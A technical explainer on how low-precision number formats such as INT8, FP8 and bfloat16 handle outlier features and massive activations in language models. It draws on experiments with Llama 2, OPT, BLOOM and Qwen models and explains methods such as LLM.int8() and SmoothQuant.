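# How low-precision number formats treat rare large activations in neural networks

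## How number formats store large values, and what rare large activations are

Low-precision number formats store each number in a neural network in 16, 8 or 4 bits, whereas ordinary scientific computing uses 32 or 64. Fewer bits save memory, reduce data movement and make arithmetic less demanding, which is especially important for language models because they multiply billions of numbers for every word. But they also lower the resolution. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, so the software must replace each number with the nearest one the format can represent, a step called quantisation.

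A network's weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they can't be listed in advance. Most activations in a language model are modest in size, but a few are very large. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) report an example from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. For one token (a word or a piece of a word), the largest activation in the model's internal vector is 35,328, while the median size across that vector is 12.4. A format that stores both numbers under one scale must span a ratio of about 2,850. In some formats, which can't span that ratio, the large value may become infinity or be reduced to the largest number available, or it may be kept while the ordinary values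 around it become zero.

### Integers with a scale

The simplest format is a whole number. By the formula that Hao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*, give for signed integers, 8 bits run from −128 to 127, and many schemes leave −128 unused to keep the range symmetric. Activations are not whole numbers in that range, so the software picks a scale. It divides every value by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and multiplies by the scale again when it needs the value back. Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, write the rule for $b$ bits as

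$$X_{\text{INT}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{X}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |X|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where $X$ is a tensor, meaning an array of numbers. For 8 bits the divisor is 127. The quantity $\Delta$ is the scale and also the step, the gap between two neighbouring values that the format can represent.

The gap between adjacent values is the same across the whole range. If the largest value in the tensor is 127, the gap is 1, and every activation is rounded to a whole number. Rounding changes an activation of 100.4 by less than half a per cent, but it reduces an activation of 0.4 to 0.

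### Floating point

Floating point is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds an exponent, and the rest hold a fraction, also called the mantissa. The value is

$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-\text{bias}} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{2^m}\right)$$

where $S$ is the sign bit, $E$ and $M$ are the exponent and fraction fields read as whole numbers, $m$ is the number of fraction bits, and the bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. A name such as E4M3 gives the widths of the fields: four exponent bits and three fraction bits, which with the sign make eight.

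Numbers that share an exponent form a binade, and three fraction bits divide each binade into eight equal steps. Between 8 and 16, E4M3 can therefore represent 8, 9, 10 and so on, while from 256 to its maximum of 448 the step is 32. An activation of 12.4 rounds to 12, and one of 300 rounds to 288. With $m$ fraction bits, the step in the binade starting at $2^k$ is $2^{k-m}$. The step doubles from one binade to the next, so the rounding error in E4M3 stays under about 6 per cent of the value, except near zero. When the exponent field is 0, the leading 1 drops out of the formula, and the remaining values, called subnormals, are evenly spaced down to zero. The smallest positive subnormal in E4M3 is $2^{-9}$, about 0.002, and anything below half of that rounds to zero.

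A step size that grows with magnitude suits tensors in which a few large values sit among many small ones. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) converted the weights and activations of models trained in 16 bits to 8-bit integers and, separately, to E4M3, with scales shared in the same way. BERT Base, a small language model, scored 88.2 out of 100 on a question-answering test in 16 bits, 76.9 in integers and 88.1 in E4M3. The larger BERT Large lost only about one point in integers, so the loss from using integers varies considerably between models.

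When the number of bits is fixed, using more of them for the exponent increases range but leaves fewer for resolution. E5M2, the other common 8-bit format, has one more exponent bit than E4M3 and one fewer fraction bit. Likewise, float16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while bfloat16 has 8 and 7. At 35,328, the step is 32 in float16 and 256 in bfloat16. The largest finite value is $(2-2^{-10}) \times 2^{15} = 65{,}504$ in float16 and $(2-2^{-7}) \times 2^{127}$ in bfloat16. Posits, a less common family, let the split between range and resolution vary with the size of the number.

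| Format | Bits | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest finite value | Dynamic range | What a larger value becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 8 | none | 127 × scale | 127 | the largest value |
| float16 | 16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | infinity |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 3.7 × 10⁷⁸ | infinity |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4 and 3 | 448 | 229,376 | 448 or "not a number" |
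| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | about 3.8 × 10⁹ | 57,344 or infinity |
| E2M1 | 4 | 2 and 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Dynamic range here is the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive value, as defined in *Number Systems for Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Alsuhli, Sakellariou and colleagues, 2023). The smallest value can be a subnormal. Without scaling, a value of 35,328 fits into float16, whose maximum is less than twice as large, but it is about 79 times the maximum of E4M3.

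The two FP8 rows each have two entries because the standard allows two outcomes. That standard, the *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), published by an industry body called the Open Compute Project, requires every implementation to offer two modes. In saturating mode, a value too large for the format becomes the largest finite value. In non-saturating mode, it becomes infinity in E5M2 and "not a number" (NaN) in E4M3, which has no infinity. The designers of E4M3 raised its maximum from 240 to 448 by giving up most of the bit patterns that usually represent special values.

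The mode depends on the product. Vasilev (2026), in *Golden Ruler*, a catalogue of number formats, notes that an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under AMD's convention and NaN in a Google software library. On Apple's Neural Engine, a single bit selects between the two outcomes, according to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026). Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one overflow can make a whole layer's output unusable, which someone will notice. A saturated value is also wrong, but the computation continues without signalling an error. For INT8 and E2M1, which have no bit pattern for infinity or NaN, the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) requires support for saturation and leaves other methods optional.

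### Overload error and granular error

Signal engineers distinguish two ways in which quantisation goes wrong. Overload error occurs when a value exceeds the range: if the format saturates at $c$, a larger value $x$ comes back as $c$, and the error is $x - c$. Granular error occurs inside the range, because the steps are too coarse. With a uniform step $\Delta$ the error of a single value lies somewhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, and if every position is equally likely, the mean squared error is

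$$\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} \frac{e^2}{\Delta}\, de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

*FP8-LM* (2023) makes much the same distinction for 8-bit floating point, under the names of representation range and representation precision.

In an integer format, widening the range reduces clipping error but increases granular error, which comes from rounding values within the range. INT8 has 127 steps on each side of zero, so if the range ends at $\pm c$, the step is $c/127$. The mean squared granular error is $c^2/(12 \times 127^2)$, which quadruples when the range doubles.

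For the Qwen3-32B pair, setting $c$ to 35,328 prevents overflow but makes the step 278, so every value smaller than 139 becomes zero, including the 12.4. The formula $\Delta^2/12$ no longer applies here because it assumes values spread over many steps. It would give a typical error of 80, while the actual error is 12.4, the entire value. Setting $c$ to 1,270 reduces the step to 10. The 12.4 then comes back as 10, which is tolerable, but the peak comes back as 1,270, which is too small by 34,058. No setting in between is a good compromise, because keeping 12.4 from rounding to zero requires a step below 24.8, which puts $c$ below about 3,150, less than a tenth of the peak.

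Chen and colleagues tested both policies on eight models. At the layer with the largest activations, they converted values to INT8, once with a scale that covered the maximum and once with a scale that let the largest 0.1 per cent of values saturate. They chose the scales using 128 sample inputs, the calibration data, and measured the ratio of signal power to error power on 256 others. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with low peaks, reached 29.1 decibels with the full range and 26.3 with saturation. Most models with medium or high peaks reached only 10 to 14 decibels with the full range and 0.2 to 0.4 with saturation, which means the error had more than 90 per cent as much power as the signal.

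The decibel score depends mostly on a few peaks, because power is calculated from squared values. For a vector of 5,120 numbers in which one is 35,328 and the rest are 12.4, a format that stored the peak exactly and turned every other number into zero would score about 32 decibels, higher than any model in the experiment. These results therefore don't establish that the full range is better, because a decibel score can't show whether a network can work without the ordinary values or without the peaks.

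Covering a wider range loses less precision in floating point than in integer formats. The usual method, described by Micikevicius and colleagues (2022), is to choose the scale so that the tensor's largest magnitude lands near the format's maximum, and to saturate any values that still overflow. Small values then fall into lower binades, where the steps are proportionally finer, so their relative error hardly changes until they become subnormal. A format's dynamic range is therefore a rough test of whether it can hold both a peak and the ordinary values under one scale. E4M3's dynamic range of 229,376 is well above the required 2,850, while INT8's 127 and E2M1's 12 are far below it.

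### Outlier features and massive activations

Where the large values occur depends on how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes a token. The model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector twice, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The first addition comes from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the second comes from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

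Both blocks begin with a normalisation, which scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The attention block then multiplies the normalised vector by three weight matrices, the attention projections, to produce the queries, keys and values. In most recent models, the feed-forward block multiplies its normalised vector by two matrices, the gate and up projections, and combines the two results element by element. A final matrix, the down-projection, maps the product back to the width of the residual stream.

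An outlier feature is a coordinate, or channel, of these vectors that is large for most tokens. Chen and colleagues credit the notion to Tim Dettmers and co-workers, who in 2022 described such channels in two early families of open models. A massive activation is a single coordinate of a single token. Under the criterion that Chen and colleagues take from Mingjie Sun and co-workers, its magnitude must exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in that token's vector. The peak in Qwen3-32B meets both conditions. The peak of 7,968 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the second because it is only about 570 times its vector's median of 13.9. These thresholds are conventions, and missing the second one makes 7,968 and 13.9 hardly any easier for a format to store together.

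The two phenomena appear in different places. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, Czakó and colleagues found outlier features mainly at the inputs of the attention projections and of the gate and up projections. Massive values appeared almost exclusively at the input of the down-projection, and exceeded 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. Their evidence comes from one 128-token passage in this one model. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) studied several Llama models, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over 100 samples. In their account, outlier features emerge from the normalisation, whose learned factors enlarge certain channels, while massive activations start in an early feed-forward block. In models with a gate projection, they start in the element-by-element product that enters the down-projection.

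From there they enter the residual stream. Later layers mostly do not recreate them, because each layer only adds to the running sum and a value of several thousand persists until something cancels it. Raman and colleagues found that the last layers roughly cancel these values. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first token has an activation of about −9,057 in one channel in the early layers, and a value of about +9,178 appears in the same channel in the second-to-last layer.

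Chen and colleagues found the largest activation in the residual stream, rather than at the down-projection, in 22 out of 24 models. This does not contradict the findings of Czakó and colleagues, who recorded only the inputs of matrix multiplications. The raw residual stream is not one of those inputs because it is always normalised first.

### Which numbers to round, and how many share a scale

Large activations harm accuracy most in schemes that round activations, but many schemes round only the weights. Weight-only quantisation stores the weights in, say, 4 bits and expands them to 16 bits just before each multiplication, while the activations stay in 16 bits. This saves memory but gives up efficient integer arithmetic, which needs both factors as integers. Czakó and colleagues report that methods which quantise both weights and activations are still noticeably less accurate than weight-only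 methods. A large activation can still cause some harm in a weight-only scheme, because it multiplies the weight's rounding error. For example, an activation of 1,000 turns a weight error of 0.001 into an output error of 1.

If a scheme quantises activations, its accuracy depends on how many of them share a scale. The coarsest choice is one scale per tensor, often fixed in advance from the largest value in the calibration data. One token with a peak of 35,328 gives every token in the tensor an INT8 step of 278, and if the scale is fixed, a later input with a larger peak causes overload. With one scale per token, only the token with the peak gets such a coarse step. This works well for massive activations, which occur on few tokens, but helps little with outlier features, which occur on nearly every token.

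Giving each channel its own scale would keep an outlier feature from reducing the precision of other channels, but it would complicate matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum over channels, $\sum_i x_i w_i$, and the hardware can add up integer products and apply the scale once at the end only if all the $x_i$ share a scale. Block scaling is a compromise. In the formats that Rouhani and colleagues specify, 32 neighbouring values share a scale, so an outlier can reduce the precision of at most 31 others, and the hardware applies one combined scale for every 32 products.

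### Where the Qwen3-32B values come from

The peak of 35,328 occurs in the residual stream, which deployed systems normally keep in 16 bits. (35,328 is an exact multiple of 256, the bfloat16 step at that size, so Chen and colleagues presumably ran the model in bfloat16.) Conversion to 8 or 4 bits happens later, at the input of a matrix multiplication, after normalisation has rescaled the vector. The pair of values is therefore a test of number formats, and converting 35,328 directly to INT8 does not predict how a quantised Qwen3-32B would perform.

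Normalisation shrinks large activations but doesn't necessarily make them smaller relative to the other values. In Qwen3-32B, whose vectors have 5,120 coordinates, dividing by the root mean square leaves no coordinate above $\sqrt{5120}$, about 72. The value of 12.4 shrinks by the same factor, to 0.025 or less, so the ratio stays at 2,850. Only the learned factor for each channel can change this ratio, and it can raise or lower it. In Llama 7B, Raman and colleagues found that massive values were smaller after normalisation but still prominent.

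The median of 12.4 describes only the vector that contains the peak, and that vector is unusual throughout. Chen and colleagues report that 90 per cent of all activations in the same layer are below 3.61 and 99 per cent are below 11.7. A typical activation is therefore much smaller than 12.4, and with one scale per tensor it would be stored less accurately than the example suggests.

In 2022 Micikevicius and colleagues tested the effect of quantising the stream. They converted a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion weights to E4M3, without a separate scale for each tensor, and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Several settings of the exponent bias matched the 16-bit model's perplexity of 10.19 when they converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications. When they converted the residual connections as well, no single setting was good enough, and even a bias of 7 gave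 12.59.

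## Llama 2: what happens when a few massive activations are changed

A low-precision format can harm a model by distorting either a massive activation or the ordinary values that share its scale. To measure the first effect separately, researchers must change only the massive activations. They have done this most thoroughly with Meta's Llama 2 models.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first mapped where massive activations occur in Llama 2. In the model with 7 billion weights (7B), they occur in two of the 4,096 channels, 1415 and 2533, and at no more than two tokens: the first token of the text, and the first full stop or line break. For a short sentence, that is four activations out of about 40,000. In one example, the four magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In the 13B model, they occur only at the first token,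 in channels 2100 and 4743, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781. In both models, the massive activations are in different channels from the outlier features, of which the paper counted 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model.

### Replacing the values with zero or with their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran text through each model up to the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model). They overwrote the massive activations in that layer's output and ran the remaining layers as usual. They measured perplexity on three text collections, including WikiText, and accuracy on five sets of questions with fixed answer choices.

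| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero reduced both models' average accuracy to slightly below what guessing would score. Guessing would score about 40 per cent, because three of the five question sets offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from losing the massive activations in particular.

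Setting the massive activations to their mean barely changed the model's performance. Sun, Chen and colleagues computed the means on 100 sequences from a separate text collection, so the replacement values contained no information about the text the model was processing. Since the model worked about as well with them, the original values were not supplying such information either. The researchers therefore compare massive activations to a bias, the constant $b$ in a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, which is the same for every input $x$.

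In the 7B model, the largest value averages 2,557 across sequences, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 per cent. In the 13B model, the variation is only about 1 per cent. Replacing a value with its mean therefore changes it by roughly those percentages. The experiment shows that the models tolerate changes of that size, but not whether they tolerate larger ones. Rounding also differs slightly from replacement by the mean, since it can move every occurrence of a value in the same direction, while replacement raises some and lowers others.

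### How a feed-forward block creates the spike

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of where these values, which they call spikes, come from. Like Raman and colleagues, they trace the spikes to an early feed-forward block. In Llama 2, this block produces them in a single step, in layer 2 of the 7B model and layer 4 of the 13B model. The earlier team made its changes in these same layers.

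Before the block combines the results of its gate and up projections, it passes the gate result through a smooth function, which for the affected tokens leaves its input nearly unchanged. Each output channel is then a sum of products of two linear functions of the block's normalised input $\mathbf{h}$, in other words a quadratic function. In the spike channels a single direction $\mathbf{s}$, taken as a vector of length 1, dominates this function, so the output of channel $k$ is roughly

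$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{h})^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the channel's gain, $d$ is the number of channels and $\theta$ is the angle between the input and $\mathbf{s}$. The factor $d$ appears because normalisation gives $\mathbf{h}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$. For a randomly oriented input $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, and the output is only about $\lambda_k$. An input that points exactly along $\mathbf{s}$ produces 4,096 times as much in Llama 2 7B.

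All the spike channels have nearly the same direction $\mathbf{s}$, so they spike together, in a ratio fixed by their gains. The four magnitudes from Llama 2 7B fit this, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477. Presumably one pair belongs to the first token and the other to the full stop or line break.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, which turns almost any token towards $\mathbf{s}$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of the 32,000 entries in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the first position, 31,887 produced a spike. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect. Later blocks change the spike by only a hundredth to a thousandth of its size, until a feed-forward block in layer 31 of 32 cancels it.

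### Super weights

Before this account, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had traced the spike to individual weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. In an early down-projection, one large input entry is multiplied by one large weight, and the product accounts for nearly all of the massive activation. They called such a weight a super weight. Setting it to zero in Llama 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B, raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy from 70 to 35 per cent. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

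The listed coordinates of the super weights match the locations of the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight writes to channel 2533 in layer 2, and in the 13B model it writes to channel 4743 in layer 4.

Removing the super weight from Llama 7B shrank the spike by 75 per cent. When Yu and colleagues restored the spike but left the weight at zero, accuracy rose to only about 50 per cent, regaining about 42 per cent of what had been lost. The weight multiplies an entry in every token's vector, so removing it also disturbs tokens that have no spike. The super-weight experiments therefore overstate the damage from the spike alone, and the direct interventions on activations are better evidence of it.

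Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in all five models for which they used the published coordinates. In OLMo-7B, an open research model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on one set of four-choice questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so a model that can no longer produce text may still rank four given answers fairly well. They also removed weights chosen by magnitude alone from five other models and saw no effect. Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest weight, so this result is weak evidence that those five models have no super weights.

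### From the spike to the attention sink

A constant in two channels of one or two tokens can affect a whole text because other tokens attend to those tokens. The first step is normalisation, which in the Llama 2 7B example, leaving aside the learned factors, turns the pair 2,622 and 1,547 into 55 and 33. It turns the pair 802 and 477, less than a third as large, into the same values. An ordinary coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to between 0.004 and 0.014. Two different tokens therefore enter the attention block as almost the same vector, with nearly everything outside the spike channels close to zero.

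The attention block computes a key and a value from this vector, and both are nearly fixed because the vector is. Each attention head (one of several parallel units in the block) compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Even when no earlier token is relevant, the head must still assign all of its weight somewhere. A token with a nearly fixed key can take the excess, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the other keys, so the sink receives most of the weight whatever the text is about.

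Sun, Chen and colleagues measured what this contributes to the output. With $C$ as the set of tokens that have massive activations, $p_i$ as the attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ as its value, they split a head's output into two sums:

$$\sum_i p_i v_i = \sum_{i \in C} p_i v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_i v_i$$

In Llama 2 7B, the first sum was nearly identical for every token in a text and similar across texts. It works as a constant added to the attention output, so the bias interpretation also applies at this later step.

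If models develop spikes because they need such a constant, supplying one directly should make the spikes unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, and its massive activations disappeared. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues reproduced this result in GPT-2 (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025), but the change didn't remove the massive activations in a Llama-style model with a billion weights, where the largest activation was 1,512 with the extra key and value and 1,416 without them.

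### How far spikes and sinks can be separated

Spikes and sinks usually occur on the same tokens because of the mechanism described above, but one can exist without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30 per cent of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token text.

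| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates on attention, computed from the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions far into a text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

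Extra normalisation shrank the spikes but left the sinks almost as common as before. Training only on predictions at positions from 1,024 onwards removed most sinks and made the spikes ten times as large. The team interprets this as a sign that sinks mainly help an attention head ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Adding a gate that can directly reduce attention output made both spikes and sinks rare.

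None of these changes made perplexity noticeably worse, so a language model of this size needs neither spikes nor large numbers of sinks. Llama 2's performance still collapses when its spikes are removed, because its later layers were trained with the spikes present. Quantisation usually starts from a trained model, so it has to account for this dependence.

### Models that survive the loss of their spikes

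The two Llama 2 models are among those sensitive to zeroing massive activations. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models and included the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which the 2024 experiments had left out. Llama 2 7B collapsed again, with perplexity on WikiText rising from 5.13 to 8,977, and two Llama 3.2 models and Mistral-7B also collapsed. The damage was serious but far milder in Falcon-7B, where perplexity rose from 10.9 to 110, and in Gemma 3 4B, where it rose from 6.9 to 172. Perplexity barely changed in several models: Gemma 3 12B went from 5.49 to 5.52, Phi-4 went from 6.08 to 6.23, and OPT-6.7B stayed at 10.99.

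Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would degrade when the spikes were zeroed. Models whose spikes rise abruptly, stay level and fall abruptly tended to degrade more, with exceptions such as Gemma-7B. This pattern may partly come from the method, because the team zeroed the spikes only where they first appeared. OPT, Phi-2 and Falcon-2-11B hardly degraded, and their spikes grow over several layers, gradually in OPT and Phi-2 and in steps in Falcon-2-11B. Later layers in such models can keep adding to the same channels, so zeroing at one point may remove only a fraction of the eventual spike.

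Removing one channel is also a milder test than removing every massive activation. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports only a minor loss on a small set of arithmetic problems when the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B is removed. This result may be compatible with the collapse of the Llama 3.2 models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found spikes in three channels of the closely related Llama 3 8B, so removing one channel from Llama-3.1-8B would presumably leave two with spikes.

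Replacing massive activations with their mean had much more uniform effects. In the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OLMo models that had massive activations, it left perplexity on WikiText unchanged to two decimals. Owen and colleagues had even used a cruder replacement, with one average for the first token and another for all later tokens. Some models need their massive activations and others don't, but none of these models appears to need the exact values.

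Without the special opening token, Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models showed no massive activations. A fixed scale chosen on calibration data that lacks this token could therefore be far too small for the same model in normal use, when the token is present.

### What this predicts for rounding

Rounding a spike to a nearby value should do little harm, because the relative error is below 0.4 per cent in bfloat16 and below about 6 per cent in E4M3, as long as the scale keeps the spike in range. The bfloat16 error is well within what both Llama 2 models tolerated. The maximum E4M3 error is close to the natural variation in the 7B model but exceeds the 1 per cent tested in the 13B model.

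Normalisation is another reason to expect the model to tolerate rounding errors. If all spike channels are too large or too small by the same proportion, normalisation almost cancels the error, just as it turned the pair 2,622 and 1,547 and the pair 802 and 477 into the same vector. Even if E4M3 rounded one channel up by 6 per cent and the other down by 6 per cent, the vector would turn by only about 3 degrees. Values are usually converted to 8 bits after normalisation, when E4M3 would store 55 and 33 as 56 and 32.

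Severe clipping is more dangerous because it changes the ratio between the channels as well as their size. If unscaled E4M3 values saturated at 448, then 2,622 and 1,547 would both become 448, and the direction would turn by about 14 degrees. None of the experiments tested a change like this, so it is unknown how much of it a model can tolerate. A scale that lets the largest 0.1 per cent of values saturate, like the one Chen and colleagues tried, would clip much more severely, closer to deletion than to rounding. In the Llama 2 7B example, it would cut the peak of 2,622 to between 11 and 46, less than 2 per cent of its size.

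Rounding can still harm a model when it preserves the spike. Yu and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of OLMo-7B to 8-bit integers, with one activation scale per token that covered the full range, so rounding barely changed the spike. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.51 to 8.70. When they removed the spike before choosing the scale and restored it in 16 bits afterwards, perplexity was 7.80. About three quarters of the increase therefore came from the coarse steps that the spike imposed on the other values in its token's vector.

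## OPT and BLOOM in 8-bit integers

The simplest kind of 8-bit quantisation reduced accuracy far more in OPT-175B than in BLOOM-176B, another open language model of almost the same size. OPT-175B is the largest of a family of models that Meta released in 2022, and BLOOM-176B is a multilingual model that the BigScience research collaboration released the same year. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) converted the weights and activations of both models to INT8 with one scale per tensor. BLOOM's average accuracy on four question sets fell from 68.2 to 64.2 per cent, while OPT's fell from 71.6 to 32.3 per cent, which is about the accuracy expected from guessing.

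### Outlier features in models of up to 13 billion weights

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced such failures to outlier features. They examined four versions of GPT-2, the six-billion-weight GPT-J, and five models that Meta had trained with its fairseq software. A channel counted as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25 per cent of the layers and for at least 6 per cent of the tokens. They chose the threshold of 6 after an experiment in which quantization stopped worsening perplexity once they kept every channel with a value that large out of INT8. They set the two percentages so that their smallest model would have a single outlier feature.

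In GPT-J, outlier features affected 62 per cent of layers and 28 per cent of tokens. In the fairseq model with 6.7 billion weights, they affected every layer and 75 per cent of tokens. A text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values in that model, all in six channels. The 13B model had seven such channels. Values in ordinary channels usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, while the most common outlier channel had a median of −40 in the 6.7B model and −58 in the 13B model.

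The models relied heavily on these channels. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, the largest attention weight fell from about 40 to 20 per cent on average, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent. Setting seven random channels to zero raised perplexity by about 0.1 per cent.

They then measured perplexity on web text for several ways of converting the fairseq models to INT8:

| Method | 125M | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
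|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| INT8, one scale per tensor | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| INT8, one scale per token and per weight column | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| INT8, one scale per tensor and a zero point | 56.66 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With one scale per tensor, the 13B model predicts text worse than the 6.7B model. A separate scale for each token helps only a little, as expected with outlier features.

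A zero point helps more. It shifts the integer range to run from the smallest value to the largest, instead of equally far on both sides of zero. Most outlier channels are always negative or always positive, so a symmetric range leaves nearly half of its steps unused. If the values run from −60 to 4, shifting the range reduces the step from 60/127, or 0.47, to 64/254, or 0.25.

### Keeping a few columns in 16 bits

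LLM.int8(), the method in the last row of the table, takes the outlier channels out of the integer multiplication. Let $X$ be the activations, with one row per token and one column per channel, and $W$ the weights. The software then works in four steps:

1. It finds the set $O$ of columns of $X$ that contain at least one value above 6.
2. It multiplies those columns by the matching rows of $W$ in 16-bit floating point.
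3. It gives each row of the remaining $X$ and each column of the remaining $W$ its own scale, rounds both to INT8, multiplies them as integers and then applies the scales.
4. It adds the two results in 16 bits.

In symbols,

$$XW \approx \sum_{h \in O} X^h W^h + S \cdot \sum_{h \notin O} X^h_{\text{INT8}}\, W^h_{\text{INT8}}$$

where $h$ numbers the channels and $S$ holds the products of the scales. More than 99.9 per cent of the values stay in INT8, and BLOOM-176B needs about half as much memory as in 16 bits. One large value is enough to move a column into $O$, so the method also catches a massive activation that occurs on a single token.

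For the Qwen3-32B pair, one INT8 scale has a step of 35,328/127, about 278, which preserves the peak but turns the median of 12.4 into zero. A separate scale per token changes nothing, because both numbers belong to the same token. The split does change the result. The peak's column goes to float16, which can represent 35,328 exactly, and the remaining columns get a scale of their own. If the largest remaining value were 124, ten times the median, the step would be 0.98 and 12.4 would come back as 12.7. (This supposes a threshold that removes only the peak's column. The threshold of 6 suits normalised inputs, and on the raw vector it would send at least half of the columns to 16 bits.)

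The drawback of LLM.int8() is speed, since the hardware has to run two multiplications and divide the columns between them. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, a 30-billion-weight version of OPT took 343 milliseconds to process four 256-token texts in 16 bits and 388 milliseconds with LLM.int8().

### SmoothQuant

Xiao and colleagues looked for a way to keep the whole multiplication in INT8. They confirmed that separate scales for the activation channels would solve the problem. OPT-66B scored 69.5 per cent in 16 bits, 33.1 with one scale per tensor, 32.9 with one per token and 69.4 with one per channel. Since integer hardware can't apply such scales efficiently, SmoothQuant rescales the channels before the multiplication and compensates in the weights:

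$$Y = \left(X\, \text{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\text{diag}(s)\, W\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max(|X_j|)^{\alpha}}{\max(|W_j|)^{1-\alpha}}$$

Dividing channel $j$ of the activations by $s_j$ and multiplying row $j$ of the weights by $s_j$ leaves the product unchanged, apart from rounding. The software can usually build the division into the learned factors of the preceding normalisation, so it adds no time when the model runs.

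The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference between channels moves into the weights. At $\alpha = 1$, all activation channels have the same maximum, and the weights take on the whole difference. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the activations and weights of each channel have equal maxima. Suppose the activations reach 64 in an outlier channel and 1 in an ordinary channel, and the weights of both channels reach 1. The outlier channel's $s_j$ is then 8, so its activations and weights both reach 8 after scaling, while the ordinary channel does not change. The INT8 step for the activations falls from 0.5 to 0.06, but the step for the weights becomes eight times as large.

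On OPT-175B, only values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 kept rounding errors small in both weights and activations. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and one fixed scale per tensor, the model's average accuracy on seven question sets was 66.8 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent in 16 bits. OPT-30B took 228 milliseconds in the speed test, a third less than in 16 bits.

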